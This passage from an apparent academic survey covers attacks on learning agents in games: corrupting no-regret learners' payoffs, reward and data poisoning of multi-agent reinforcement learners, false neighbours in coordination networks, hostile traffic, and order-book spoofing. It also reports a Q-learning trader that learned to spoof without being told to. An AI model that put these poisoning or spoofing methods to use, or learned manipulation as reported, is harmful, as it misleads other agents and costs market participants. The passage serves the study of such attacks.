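The bound can be tightened in the two-firm market, where the change never exceeds 1.12 times that distance. With the fastest rule, the expected distance shrinks at least as fast as T^(−1/4), so the expected total is of order T^(3/4), or about 1,000 over 10,000 rounds. Yao and colleagues' proof contains a similar proportional bound for every game it covers, so the same step should improve their general result.

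The budget stays low only if the victim's output settles. If firm 1 keeps exploring with a fixed radius of 4, its output is always 4 units away from its base quantity, and the adversary has to change its reports by about 4 a day indefinitely.

Under the theorem, the shift must also stay below β/L, where β measures how strongly the game pulls players towards equilibrium and L measures how much the curvature of the victim's payoff varies with the players' actions. In Cournot competition with linear demand, the curvature is constant, so the shift has no limit. In a Tullock contest, where players spend effort on a chance of winning a prize, the permitted shift shrinks as the number of players grows.

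The guaranteed effect is small compared with the actual one. In the two-firm market with d = 10, the theorem guarantees that the equilibrium will move by at least 3.3 units, but it actually moves by 14.9.

### What the adversary must know

The adversary must know the victim's payoff function, but it does not need to know how any player learns. To compute 80 − x₂/2, it needs the demand curve, firm 1's unit cost and firm 2's current output. It must also see each round's actions before it alters the report. A competitor would know its own output and might estimate demand well, but it would usually have to guess the victim's cost.

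The attack requires more corruption if the adversary guesses the victim's payoffs wrong. If it believes that firm 1's unit cost is 1.1 instead of 1, it computes a rebate of 79 − x₂/2. This rebate does not depend on firm 1's output, so firm 1's choices are unaffected and play still settles at 46.7 and 66.7 units. But the reported profit stays 1 too low every day, so the total corruption grows in proportion to time and an accountant could find it. Yao and colleagues suggest that an adversary might learn the victim's payoff function by observing play, but leave this to future work.

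### Why faster learners are cheaper to mislead

With a larger α, the learner converges faster and the adversary needs a smaller corruption budget. A designer can therefore make the learner harder to mislead by slowing it down.

Yao and colleagues prove this for the rule of Lin and colleagues, whose learning rate normally falls as t^(−1/2). If the rate instead falls as t^(−φ), with φ between ½ and 1, the players still reach the honest equilibrium as long as the total corruption stays within order T^ρ for some ρ below (1 + φ)/2. At the normal setting the threshold is T^(3/4), which is also the order at which the attack succeeds in the two-firm market. Yao and colleagues' general bounds leave a gap between T^(3/4) and T^(5/6). The players converge at full speed only if the corruption stays within T^(1/4), or about 10 over 10,000 rounds.

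This protection makes learning much slower. To withstand corruption of order T^(5/6), the best choice of φ is 8/9, with which the squared error shrinks only as T^(−1/9). Cutting that error tenfold would take a billion times as many rounds, instead of a hundred times as many. The designer also has to guess in advance how much corruption the adversary can introduce. An adversary that can introduce more than expected can still move the slower learner's equilibrium, even though its average change per round goes to zero.

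This trade-off may not apply to every learning rule. For the rule of Bravo and colleagues, the theory shows that slowing down helps against attacks that only delay convergence, but it does not show that slowing down helps against attacks that move the equilibrium.

### Simulations with 10, 50 and 100 firms

Yao and colleagues tested the attack in Cournot markets with the same demand and cost as the two-firm example. Each firm could make between 0 and 50 units, and the adversary falsified one firm's reports. The shift was 10 in the main experiment and −10 in a second one. The table gives the equilibrium outputs calculated from the market's formulas.

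| Firms | Honest output per firm | Shift of 10: victim, each other firm | Shift of −10: victim, each other firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 16.4 | 0, 18.0 | 34.5, 14.5 |
| 50 | 3.5 | 0, 3.6 | 23.1, 3.1 |
| 100 | 1.8 | 0, 1.8 | 21.6, 1.6 |

In both experiments, play under attack levelled off away from the honest equilibrium. With ten firms, the total corruption grew more slowly than the number of rounds and was smallest against the fastest learner, as the theory predicts. The results were similar when the firms had different costs.

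The main experiment does not fit the theorem well because its shift of 10 is too large. A shift of 9 is enough to drive the victim out of a market with ten firms, and 0.9 is enough with a hundred. With a larger shift, the victim's false best response is negative, so the victim cannot reach it and the corruption does not fade to zero. By the attack's formula, the corruption under a shift of 10 settles at about 1 a round with ten firms and 9 with a hundred.

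Yao and colleagues report that the attack moves the equilibrium less when there are more firms, and they take this as support for their bound. With a shift of 10, the floor at zero causes this decline, because a firm in a larger market has less output to lose. With a shift of −10, the equilibrium should move slightly more as firms are added, by about 19 units for ten firms and 20 for a hundred according to the formulas. The paper reports a decline there too, perhaps because play had not fully settled.

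Yao and colleagues also found that the shift of −10 lowered social welfare in the ten-firm market. If welfare means the firms' combined profit, the formulas also give a fall, from about 134 to 120. But the victim's profit rises from 13.4 to 25.1, and buyers get more goods at a lower price.

### Redesigning the whole game

An adversary that can change every player's payoffs can choose the exact outcome. *Game Redesign in No-regret Game Playing* (Ma, Wu and Zhu, 2021) studies a designer who knows the original game and wants the players to choose a particular set of actions. The players are no-regret learners with bandit feedback. The designer leaves the payoffs of the target outcome unchanged and changes the others so that each player's target action becomes dominant.

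In one version of the prisoner's dilemma, each prisoner loses 2 if both stay silent and 4 if both betray. If only one betrays, the betrayer loses 1 and the silent prisoner loses 5. The designer changes only the losses in this last case, to 2.5 for the betrayer and 1.5 for the silent prisoner. Each prisoner now does better by staying silent, whatever the other does, and when both stay silent they see their true payoffs.

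The designer's total change to payoffs stays small because the players learn efficiently. If every departure from the target lowers a player's payoff by at least 0.5, a player whose regret is 100 can depart at most 200 times, and the designer changes payoffs only in those rounds. With a standard bandit algorithm, the number of departures and the total change to payoffs both grow in proportion to √T, where T is the number of rounds.

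The method needs room to make the alternatives look worse than the target. In rock-paper-scissors, a player steered to play rock against paper already gets the worst possible result, so there is no such room. The designer can instead start by reporting a milder loss for the target and gradually move the reports towards the true loss, while keeping the target slightly better than the alternatives. This raises the cost to order T^(3/4). Ma and colleagues simulated four games.

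| Game | Target | Rounds at target, T = 10,000 | Rounds at target, T = 10 million | Average change per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | Both stay silent | 85% | 99% | 0.71, falling to 0.03 |
| Volunteer's dilemma, three players | All volunteer | 60% | 98% | 0.98, falling to 0.05 |
| Shared pasture, two farmers | 10 sheep each instead of 12 | 41% | 98% | 9.4, falling to 0.5 |
| Rock-paper-scissors | Rock against paper | 34% | 88% | 1.7, falling to 0.40 |

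A fractional payoff would look odd in rock-paper-scissors, so Ma and colleagues also tried a version of the attack in which the learner sees only wins and losses, drawn at random so that their average matches the intended fractional payoff. This version worked almost as well as the one with fractional payoffs.

The mathematics is the same whether the designer means to help or harm the players. In the pasture game, for example, the target raises the farmers' total income.

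### Changing rewards and actions

*Efficient Adversarial Attacks on Online Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Liu and Lai, 2023) studies Markov games, in which the players' joint actions determine both their rewards and the next state. An adversary positioned between the players and the environment can replace an action before it takes effect, change a reward before the player sees it, or do both. The true rewards lie between 0 and 1, and falsified rewards must stay in that range because a reward outside it would be easy to detect.

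Liu and Lai prove that either power alone can fail, even if the adversary knows the game completely. A successful attack makes the players follow the target policy in almost every round, so an attack that interferes little has to leave those rounds untouched. The adversary can only make deviating from the policy less attractive, and sometimes it can't.

- **Changing actions only:** Suppose the target pays a player 0.1 and every other combination of actions pays it more. Whatever the adversary substitutes for a disobedient action, the player earns at least 0.1, so disobedience never looks worse.
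- **Changing rewards only:** Suppose the target action pays 0.1 and leads to a poor market where the player earns another 0.1. A different action leads to a rich market where the target policy earns 1. The adversary can report 0 for the first step of the detour, but the player still earns 1 at the second. If obedient players also often reach the rich market by other routes, the adversary cannot cheaply falsify rewards there.

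The adversary can solve this problem by manipulating both actions and rewards. Whenever a player departs from the target, the adversary substitutes the target action and reports a reward of 0. Departures then never lead to a better state, and they always earn less than the target action if its true reward is positive. If two players each have a regret of 100 and the target action's reward is at least 0.5 at every step, they depart at most 400 times in total and the attack cost is at most 800.

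This adversary needs to know only the target policy, not the game or the learning algorithms, because its greater power makes up for the missing knowledge. If it does not know which policy would serve it best, it can begin with an exploration phase, in which it overrides every action, reports a reward of 1 to everyone, and records what each combination of actions earns for itself. Liu and Lai show that against V-learning, a standard algorithm, both the amount of tampering and the adversary's shortfall from the best possible outcome are of order K^(2/3) over K episodes.

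### Poisoned records and poisoned peers

Some learners train on a fixed set of records instead of live feedback, and an adversary can alter the rewards in those records beforehand. *Reward-Poisoning Attacks on Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, McMahan and colleagues, 2022) uses a linear program to find the smallest changes that make each player's target action dominant.

Attacking all players together can require less change to the recorded payoffs than attacking each one separately. In one example, a player earns 3 or 1 from its first action, depending on what the other player does, and 2 or 0 from its second. The first action is better in both cases, so an adversary that wants both players to choose it has nothing to change. An adversary that ignored the other player's role would see only that the first action sometimes earns 3 and sometimes 1, while the second sometimes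 earns 2 and sometimes 0, and would alter records unnecessarily. If the records lack any combination of actions in any state, the attack cannot force some learners to the target.

Wu, McMahan and colleagues (2024), in *Data Poisoning to Fake a Nash Equilibrium in Markov Games*, drop that requirement for two-player zero-sum games. Their weaker goal is to make the target the only Nash equilibrium of the falsified game. If the target is a pair of definite actions, it is enough that each player would do strictly worse by switching alone.

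In an example game, the row player wins 1 if the choices match (Top with Left, or Bottom with Right) and loses 1 otherwise. The game has no equilibrium in which each player always chooses the same action. An adversary wants the players to learn Top and Left, with a margin of 0.1, and the players learn by averaging the recorded payoffs. The data contain 10 records of Top against Left and 100 of Top against Right.

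An attacker can give the column player a reason to avoid Right by lowering the row player's payoff for Top against Left from 1 to −0.9 in the 10 records and raising the payoff for Top against Right from −1 to −0.8 in the 100 records. These changes total 39. In the real game, the column player then loses 1 every round. The more obvious plan, lowering the first payoff to 0.9 and raising the second to 1, also gives the column player a reason to avoid Right, but its changes total 201. The linear program finds such smaller changes automatically.

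An adversary that cannot change the records or the rewards may still control another player while the victim trains. *Implicit Poisoning Attacks in Two-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Mohammadi, Nöther and colleagues, 2023) describes a victim that earns 1 by matching its peer's choice of a or b, a fixed amount r by doing nothing, and 0 otherwise. The peer normally plays a, so the victim learns to play a. To teach it to do nothing, the adversary makes the peer choose at random, which cuts the expected reward from guessing to 0.5. This works if r is 0.6 but not if r is 0.4, because no mixture of a and b lowers the best guess's expected reward below 0.5. With direct access to the rewards, the adversary could raise r above 1. Mohammadi and colleagues prove that it is NP-hard to decide whether an adversary can achieve a given target through a peer.

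An adversary can also feign preferences by spreading false information instead of acting them out. *Inception* (McMahan, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a game in which the victim prefers to play Up if the attacker plays Right, and Down if the attacker plays Left. The attacker earns 5 when the victim plays Up and the attacker plays Left, and nothing otherwise. A victim that knows this expects Left and plays Down. If the attacker spreads a false story that it prefers Right, the victim plays Up, and the attacker plays Left and earns 5. The attacker needs no access to the victim's data, because a player usually knows its own payoffs but relies on outside sources for those of others.

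### Attacking an unknown learner in an unknown environment

Rakhsha and colleagues study an adversary that can change rewards but not actions, and that initially knows nothing about the environment or the learning algorithm. Learners enter the same environment one after another, as copies of a virtual assistant might. The adversary assumes only that each learner is efficient, meaning that the share of rounds in which it makes clearly bad choices shrinks toward zero.

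1. **Exploration:** The adversary replaces every reward with the result of a fair coin toss, 0 or 1. No action is now better than any other, but a learner can be sure of this only by trying all of them many times. While it does so, the adversary records the true rewards and how the environment responds.
2. **Attack:** The adversary works out which environments are consistent with its records. For the remaining learners, it lowers the reported reward of each non-target action by enough to make the target best in all of those environments. It leaves the target's rewards unchanged.

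Suppose there is only one state, where the target action earns 0.3 on average and another action earns 0.6, and the adversary wants the target to look better by 0.1. With full knowledge, it would subtract 0.4 from the other action's reward. If its estimates could be off by 0.05 either way, it has to allow for the target earning as little as 0.25 and the other action as much as 0.65, so it subtracts 0.5. Better estimates would reduce the extra 0.1 but would use up more learners in the first phase.

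Rakhsha and colleagues prove that the attack's average cost per step goes to zero as the number of learners and the length of each one's training grow. After exploration ends, the cost is close to what an adversary with full knowledge would incur. Xu and Singh later developed an attack on learners that use neural networks, in *Black-Box Targeted Reward Poisoning Attack Against Online Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023). In their experiments, it led popular algorithms to a variety of target policies on a limited budget.

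Both results concern single learners. Rakhsha and colleagues' method requires the environment to stay the same, so that what the adversary records in the first phase still holds in the second. In a market, the environment includes rivals that are still learning, and their behaviour would change once the attack began. The exploration phase of Liu and Lai's attack works in games, but only because the adversary controls every player's actions while it gathers data.

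## Adversaries in coordination and routing networks

In the two-firm market, each firm's output directly affected the other's profit, but a learner in a large network may respond only to its neighbours' choices or to the traffic on the roads it uses. An adversary can then interfere in a few places and rely on the learners' responses to spread the effect, so the harm depends on the network's structure as well as the learning rule.

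### Coordinating with neighbours

*The Impact of Complex and Informed Adversarial Behavior in Graphical Coordination Games* (Paarporn, Canty and colleagues, 2019) studies agents that choose between two conventions, x and y, such as two competing technologies. For each neighbour, an agent earns 1 + a if both use x, 1 if both use y, and 0 if they differ. Since a is positive, the agents' total payoff is highest when everyone uses x.

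The agents follow a rule called log-linear learning. At each step, one agent chosen at random reconsiders while the others keep their current choices. It picks y with probability

P(y) = exp(βU_y) / [exp(βUₓ) + exp(βU_y)],

where Uₓ and U_y are what each convention would earn against its neighbours' current choices. This is the softmax formula again, applied to present payoffs instead of running totals. The agent has to know both payoffs, which is more than bandit feedback provides. The larger β is, the more reliably it picks the better convention. As β grows, the network comes to spend almost all its time in the arrangement with the highest total payoff, whatever its shape.

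The adversary attaches false neighbours to some of the agents, at most one each. A false neighbour displays x or y as the adversary chooses, and the agent treats it as real. The table shows how an agent in a line responds when a = 0.5 and β = 10.

| Real neighbours use | False neighbour | x earns | y earns | Chance of choosing y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One x, one y | None | 1.5 | 1 | 0.7% |
| One x, one y | Displays y | 1.5 | 2 | 99.3% |
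| Both x | Displays y | 3 | 1 | 2 in a billion |
| Both y | None | 0 | 2 | Almost 100% |

Suppose agents 1 and 2 use y and everyone further along the line uses x. If the adversary attaches a false neighbour using y to agent 3, that agent will almost certainly switch to y when it next reconsiders, as long as a is below 1. This is because agent 3 would earn 2 from y and only 1 + a from x. The adversary can then move the false neighbour to agent 4, then to agent 5, and so spread the worse convention along the line.

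A single false neighbour cannot advance the boundary reliably. Once it moves from agent 3 to agent 4, agent 3 prefers x again until agent 4 flips. Agents 3 and 4 are equally likely to reconsider first, so the boundary is as likely to retreat as to advance. A second false neighbour prevents this retreat by staying with agent 3 until agent 4 has flipped.

An adversary needs many more false neighbours if it cannot move them. Suppose it wants to keep a row of L agents on y, with agents on x at both ends. If the whole row switched to x, it would gain L + 1 links worth 1 + a each, and lose L − 1 links worth 1 each plus its links to the false neighbours. The adversary therefore needs at least a(L + 1) + 2 false neighbours, which is 13 for 20 agents and a = 0.5. An adversary that can move its false neighbours needs three, one at each end of the row and one to win back lost agents.

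### Moving or knowing the network

Paarporn and colleagues compare four adversaries on rings, where each agent has two neighbours. A static adversary fixes its false neighbours in advance, while a dynamic one can change their positions and displays in response to the agents' choices. An informed adversary knows the network and can target particular agents. An uninformed one cannot. In the long run, on very large rings, an adversary that can influence a share γ of the agents reduces their total payoff to the following fraction of the maximum, for a below 1:

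- **Static and uninformed:** 1 (no damage) if γ < a, and (1 − aγ)/(1 − a²) otherwise.
- **Static and informed:** 1 − γ/(1 + a) if γ ≤ a, and less than 1/(1 + a) otherwise.
- **Dynamic and uninformed:** 1/(1 + a) for any γ above zero.
- **Dynamic and informed:** as low as (ℓ + a)/[(1 + a)(ℓ + 2)], where ℓ is (2 + a)/(1 − a) rounded up. It reaches this minimum once γ is at least 2/(ℓ + 2), or 4/(ℓ + 2) if a is below ½.

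With a = 0.5, these results give the following percentages.

| Share of agents influenced | Static, uninformed | Static, informed | Dynamic, uninformed | Dynamic, informed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 | 93 | 67 | 62 |
| 30% | 100 | 80 | 67 | 52 |
| 50% | 100 | 67 | 67 | 52 |
| 70% | 87 | At most 61 | 67 | 52 |
| 100% | 67 | 52 | 67 | 52 |

An adversary gains more from being able to move than from knowing the network when γ < a, and less when γ > a. A few moving false neighbours can convert the whole ring to y, which is the worst an uninformed adversary can do. An informed adversary with enough false neighbours can also make the agents disagree. When a = 0.5, its most damaging pattern alternates groups of five agents on y with groups of two on x, because the links between groups earn nothing.

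The dynamic adversary's budget can be very small. In the proof, an uninformed adversary fixes T false neighbours in place to obstruct any return to x, and moves others around at random. On a ring, this works if a < T/(T + 1). With a = 0.5, two fixed false neighbours and one that moves are enough, however long the ring is. With a = 0.9, the adversary needs ten fixed ones.

The results describe the limit of very large β, which can take extremely long to reach. Paarporn and colleagues ran simulations of a million steps with β = 25. At that setting, if a = 0.5 and everyone uses x, an agent with a false y neighbour switches with a probability of about 2 × 10⁻²², so an attack on a network that had settled on x would almost certainly not begin before the simulation ended. The simulations of informed adversaries started from the arrangement the adversary wanted, so they show that the damage lasts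 but not that the adversary could cause it in a reasonable time.

The zero-damage result for static, uninformed adversaries assumes that the false neighbours land in the places least useful to the adversary. If they landed at random, some could cluster closely enough to keep a few agents on y even when γ is below a.

Extra links make the network more robust. If each agent is linked to the k nearest agents on each side, an agent at the boundary has k neighbours playing x and k playing y. One false neighbour raises the payoff for playing y to k + 1, while the payoff for playing x is k(1 + a). Uninformed adversaries can therefore do no damage if a is at least 1/k, whatever their budget. With a = 0.5, two links on each side are enough.

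An operator can also change the payoffs that its agents learn from, a defence studied in *A risk-security tradeoff in graphical coordination games* (2019). For example, the operator could make agents count a match on x as 2.1 instead of 1.5, so that one false neighbour could no longer flip an agent at the boundary. But then an agent with one neighbour on x and two that can only use y would choose x, and earn 1.5 instead of 2. The right defence depends on what the adversary is trying to do, and *Exploiting an Adversary's Intentions in Graphical Coordination Games* (2020) examines how much is lost when a network is designed for the wrong type of adversary.

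### Hostile traffic on two roads

In a congestion game, drivers choose routes and each road gets slower as it fills. At equilibrium, no driver can save time by switching routes. In *Congestion Games with Malicious Players*, Babaioff, Kleinberg and Papadimitriou (2008) add a player that controls some of the traffic and uses it to maximise everyone else's average delay.

One of their examples has two identical roads. Suppose that 2,000 cars travel each day and that the delay on each road, in hours, is the square of its traffic in thousands of cars. With no hostile traffic, 1,000 cars take each road and the trip takes an hour.

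Now a hostile player controls 1,000 of the cars. If it always sends them down the first road, the honest drivers take the second and still need only an hour. If it then switches to the second road, the trip takes four hours until the honest drivers move again, so no fixed choice of roads is stable. At equilibrium, the hostile player sends all its cars down one road chosen at random each day, and the honest drivers split evenly between the two roads. The trip takes 2.25 hours on the road with the hostile cars and 0.25 hours on the other, an average of 1.25 hours.

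If the hostile share of all traffic is s, the same calculation gives an average of 1 + s² hours. Hostile control of half the traffic adds 25 per cent to the average delay, and control of a tenth adds 1 per cent. The harm comes from unpredictability combined with delays that rise faster and faster as traffic grows. If delay were proportional to traffic, the two roads would take 1.5 and 0.5 hours, and the average would still be 1 hour.

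### How much harm a given share can do

Babaioff and colleagues define the price of malice as the proportional increase in honest drivers' delay per unit of hostile share, when that share is very small. If the price is 4 and 1 per cent of drivers turn hostile, the others' delay rises by about 4 per cent. In the table, s is again the hostile share of traffic, and d is the percentage by which delay rises when traffic increases by 1 per cent.

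| Network | Honest drivers | Effect on their delay |
|---|---|---|
| Separate parallel roads, linear delays | Selfish | No increase over the ordinary equilibrium |
| Separate parallel roads, linear delays | Centrally routed | At most s/2 above the best possible average |
| Two parallel roads, squared delays | Selfish | Increase of s² |
| m parallel roads plus a route that uses them all | Selfish | Increase of about d(m − 1)s for small s |
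| A network with a tempting shared shortcut | Selfish | Decrease of about ds/9 for small s |

The first row follows from counting cars. If honest drivers were slower than before, every road previously in use would have to carry more traffic, which is impossible because the total number of cars has not changed.

The second row comes from *The Effect of Malice on Social Optimum in Linear Load Balancing Games* (Chakrabarty, Karande and Sangwan, 2009), which also shows that a hostile player in this setting can do no more harm than the same number of selfish drivers. The paper's bound may overstate the harm. It relies on a simple plan in which the central router scales down its ideal traffic pattern, and in the example where that plan performs worst, a different plan keeps the delay close to the ideal.

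Hostile traffic does far more harm when one route shares roads with many others. In the fourth row, each hostile car takes a long path that uses all m roads, while each honest car uses only one. With five roads and delays that grow as the fourth power of traffic, the price of malice is 16.

In the last row, honest drivers benefit from the hostile player, an effect Babaioff and colleagues call the windfall of malice. The honest drivers are selfish, and they overuse the shortcut and slow each other down. The hostile player adds traffic to every road that can become congested, which pushes some honest drivers onto a road with a fixed delay, where they don't slow anyone down. Babaioff and colleagues leave open how large the price of malice can be in a general network.

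Honest drivers may also not know who is hostile. *Malicious Bayesian Congestion Games* (Gairing, 2008) models a finite number of players, each of whom is hostile with some probability. An equilibrium in which nobody randomises may not exist, and deciding whether one does is NP-complete, even if delays are linear and only one player might be hostile.

### Drivers who are still learning

All these figures describe equilibria, and drivers who are still learning can fare much worse. Suppose the 1,000 honest drivers in the two-road example all take whichever road was faster yesterday. A hostile player that knows this can send its cars the same way. The other road is then empty, so everyone switches to it together the next day. The trip takes four hours every day, compared with an average of 1.25 hours at equilibrium.

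These drivers have high regret, because they would have averaged two hours by staying on either road. The two roads' delays can never add up to more than four hours, so at least one must average two hours or less. Drivers with no regret would therefore average at most two hours whatever the hostile player did, a limit still well above the equilibrium figure.

Stronger guarantees hold when every driver is a learner. *Regret Minimization and the Price of Total Anarchy* (Blum, Hajiaghayi and colleagues, 2008) shows that if a finite number of drivers face linear delays and all have vanishing regret, their average total delay is at most 2.5 times the lowest possible, even if traffic never settles down. The same bound applies to the worst equilibrium. Blum, Even-Dar and Ligett (2010) show that when there are very many drivers, each with little effect on traffic and all with vanishing regret, traffic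 approaches equilibrium at a rate that depends on their regret and on how steeply delays rise.

Neither of these guarantees covers hostile drivers. Blum, Hajiaghayi and colleagues prove results that hold however the other players behave, but for other kinds of game. In one, k sellers choose locations to attract n customers, and any seller with vanishing regret gets at least n/(2k − 2) of them on average. With five sellers and 100 customers, that is 12.5, compared with a fair share of 20. Another result covers a class of games that includes a version of traffic routing, but it requires that total welfare never fall when players join, whereas extra cars on a congested road slow everyone down. They also note that in some games, players who behave arbitrarily can do unlimited harm to no-regret learners.

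In recent simulations, both the adversaries and their targets learn. In *RouteRL* (2025), 100 simulated human drivers first learn their routes over 100 days. Some then become autonomous vehicles that use reinforcement learning. In a run on a Cologne road network, 40 of the 100 drivers became autonomous vehicles with a malicious objective, and their introduction increased the human drivers' travel times. The autonomous vehicles arrived earlier than the humans under every objective tested, including the malicious one.

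*Impact of Collective Behaviors of Autonomous Vehicles on Urban Traffic Dynamics* (2025) reports that malicious vehicles slowed human drivers in some parts of the network, while humans elsewhere were unaffected or travelled faster. The malicious vehicles spread more evenly over the available routes than the other vehicles did, and some took the slowest route, because their reward depended only on delaying humans. Since these vehicles had to learn how to delay humans, a better-planned attack might do more harm.

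A hostile player with a small share of the traffic does the most harm by choosing the route where one more car adds the most to other drivers' total delay. *Autonomous vehicles need social awareness to find optima in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2025) uses a similar quantity for the opposite purpose, by including in each vehicle's reward the extra travel time it causes.

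## Misleading trading algorithms with false orders

An adversary in a financial market can mislead other traders by placing orders it does not intend to carry out, much as a false neighbour in the coordination game displays a choice nobody has made. This practice is called spoofing. Exchanges publish a limit order book, which lists unfilled offers to buy or sell at stated prices. Many traders use the book to judge supply and demand, so a large false buy order can make them expect a higher price. The spoofer sells to them at that price and cancels the false order. The spoofer needs no access to anyone else's software or records.

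### A small order book

Suppose an order book contains the orders below, and a spoofer adds a bid for 200 units at 100. This is one step below the best bid, so sellers will trade with the four units bid at 101 first.

| Price | Units for sale | Units bid for, before | Units bid for, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 103 | 5 | | |
| 102 | 4 | | |
| 101 | | 4 | 4 |
| 100 | | 6 | 206 |

A trader that always bids 4 below its own estimate of the asset's value is immune, because it ignores the book. Other traders watch the imbalance,

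(units bid for − units for sale) / (units bid for + units for sale),

which runs from −1 to 1. Over the whole book, the false bid raises it from 0.05 to 0.92. At the best prices alone it stays at zero. To mislead a trader that reads only the best prices, the spoofer would have to bid at 101, where someone might actually sell to it.

In *Spoofing Order Books with Learning Algorithms* (2023), Cartea, Chang and García-Arenas measured how trading on Nasdaq varies with the imbalance at the best prices. When Apple's book was roughly balanced, with an imbalance between −1/3 and 1/3, market buy orders arrived 0.176 times a second and averaged 111 shares. When the imbalance was above 1/3, they arrived 0.525 times a second and averaged 62 shares. Buyers therefore took about 33 shares a second instead of 20, which helps anyone selling shares. Part of the difference probably reflects genuine demand,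 so a false order might have a smaller effect.

Some traders learn from the history of orders as well as the current book. *Spoofing the Limit Order Book* (Wang and Wellman, 2017) simulates traders that estimate a bid's chance of success as S/(S + R). S is the number of remembered bids at that price or lower that traded, plus the number of sell orders at that price or lower. R is the number of bids at that price or higher that found no seller. The trader chooses the bid with the highest expected gain. If it counts each unit of a false bid as a failed bid, R rises and the trader underestimates the chance of success for bids at or below the false bid's price.

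| Bid | S | R before | Expected gain before | R after | Expected gain after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6 | 2 | 4 × 6/8 = 3.00 | 202 | 4 × 6/208 = 0.12 |
| 101 | 8 | 1 | 3 × 8/9 = 2.67 | 1 | 3 × 8/9 = 2.67 |

The false bid makes it look as though bids at 100 almost never succeed, so the trader raises its bid to 101. In the simulations, a recent order counts as only a fraction of a failure, but the trader would raise its bid even if each false unit counted as a tenth of a failure.

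### Why traders keep reading the book

Wang and Wellman's markets have 28 or 65 traders, who choose among eleven strategies. Four of the strategies use the belief calculation above. The other seven, called zero intelligence, set prices from a noisy estimate of the asset's value and a random profit margin. Some of these seven accept a quoted price if it is good enough, so spoofing can affect them indirectly. Wang and Wellman looked for approximate Nash equilibria in the traders' choice of strategy in each of nine market environments.

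Without a spoofer, at least some traders learned from the book in most of these equilibria. Nobody used the book in two of the 28-trader markets, where the asset's value moved a lot and traders observed it fairly well. Traders generally earned more in total and prices stayed closer to the asset's underlying value when traders could learn from the book than when they had only zero-intelligence strategies.

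The spoofer keeps a bid for 200 units one step below the best bid, in markets where the average depth on each side is only 12 or 30 units. It moves this bid as soon as the best bid changes, so nobody ever sells to it. Prices rose in every market that contained learners. The learners lost more money than the zero-intelligence traders gained. Where learners were in the majority, the price rise kept growing for much of the session, because their higher bids confirmed one another's false beliefs.

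When Wang and Wellman let traders choose their strategies again with the spoofer present, fewer traders learned from the order book, but some still did in most markets. Total earnings generally fell, but stayed above those in markets where no traders learned from the book. Individual traders therefore had reason to keep using the order book even though they knew it might contain false orders.

Spoofing added little to the profit of Wang and Wellman's manipulator, which bought below the asset's long-run average value and sold above it. Its average profit rose from 201.8 without spoofing to 206.1 with it (2 per cent) in the 28-trader markets, and from 46.3 to 50.5 (9 per cent) in the 65-trader markets. Real spoofers may gain more. Cartea and colleagues report that Lee and colleagues (2013) found substantial extra profits from spoofing in account-level data from the Korea Exchange.

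A 2024 follow-up, *The Effect of Liquidity on the Spoofability of Financial Markets* by Gu, Wang and colleagues, tested more profitable spoofers, including one that used reinforcement learning to set its selling price, and added a market maker, a trader that continually offers both to buy and to sell. When the market maker posted many orders close to the asset's value, spoofing earned less and did less harm. The market maker's low-priced sell orders add to S in the belief formula, so low bids look more likely to succeed, and they also undercut the spoofer's own sell order. In the most liquid market, the best fixed margin for a spoofer's sell order was 10 price steps above its estimate of the asset's value, compared with 140 in the least liquid.

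### Who gains and who loses

In *Learning Not to Spoof*, Byrd (2022) simulated a larger market with 500 random traders, 500 value traders and 10 order-book traders. The random traders bid around a private valuation. The value traders buy when the price is below their valuation and sell when it is above, and the order-book traders predict short-term price moves from the order book. Byrd added a hand-coded spoofer that buys shares, places large bids just below the best bid, waits for the price to rise, sells, and cancels the bids. He ran 1,160 simulated market days, 200 of them with the spoofer in an honest mode.

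The order-book traders lost and the other two groups gained. According to Byrd, this is because the order-book traders normally exploit the others and can no longer do so. The table gives average daily profits per trader in dollars for this spoofer and for three learning agents that Byrd later put in its place.

| Agent added to the market | The agent | Nine order-book traders | Fastest order-book trader | Value traders | Random traders |
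|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written spoofer | 88,985 | −267,769 | −15,494 | 1,011 | 3,661 |
| Learner that cannot place waiting bids | 405 | −1,776 | 2,123 | −32 | 59 |
| Unrestricted learner | 61,764 | −756,587 | −214,718 | 3,413 | 10,510 |
| Learner trained not to spoof | 21,871 | −83,964 | −12,070 | 227 | 1,263 |

Multiplying these averages by the number of traders gives each group's total gain or loss. With the hand-written spoofer, the ten order-book traders together lost about 2.4 million dollars a day. The spoofer gained less than 4 per cent of that, and the rest went to the thousand traders who did not read the order book. The harm a spoofer does can therefore be much larger than its profit.

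### Learning to spoof without being told to

Byrd's unrestricted learner used Q-learning, the method behind the pricing algorithms that Rocher and colleagues attacked. It could buy at the going price, place a bid slightly below it, refresh that bid, cancel its orders, sell its shares or do nothing. Its reward was its trading profit minus a small fee for each request to the exchange. None of these actions is spoofing by itself, but the learner came to combine them in an order that raised the price before it sold.

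To check whether the unrestricted learner was spoofing, Byrd trained a neural network to recognise spoofing from sequences of 20 actions. The network's average score was 0 for a hand-written honest rule, 0.84 for a spoofing rule and 0.76 for the learner. The learner did not discover every part of the method itself, because Byrd chose the size of its waiting bids. Its average daily profit varied between about 24,000 and 121,000 dollars depending on that size.

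Cartea and colleagues reach a similar conclusion without training a particular algorithm. They derive the best strategy for a market maker that earns the gap between buying and selling prices but dislikes holding a large inventory. The strategy can depend on the market maker's inventory and on whether buy or sell orders dominate the order book. If large orders can shift this balance and certain conditions on trading rates hold, the best strategy sometimes places a large order on one side of the book and then an order on the other. Any algorithm that finds the best strategy will therefore learn to do this.

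For every Nasdaq stock they examined, Cartea and colleagues found a range of inventory aversion in which a market maker would spoof. Market makers that tolerate more inventory spoof more often, and a narrower gap between the best bid and ask prices reduces the incentive. The data come from ordinary trading, so the result depends on other traders responding to false orders much as they do to genuine ones.

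The market maker sometimes wants its large order to trade, because it can then complete a quick purchase and resale. García Arenas (2025), in *Information-based models in centralised and decentralised exchanges*, therefore treats spoofing as one case of a broader kind of manipulation, the case in which the market maker hopes nobody accepts the large order. This distinction matters legally because the US definition of spoofing depends on an intent to cancel. Two learning market makers can also learn to coordinate their manipulation.

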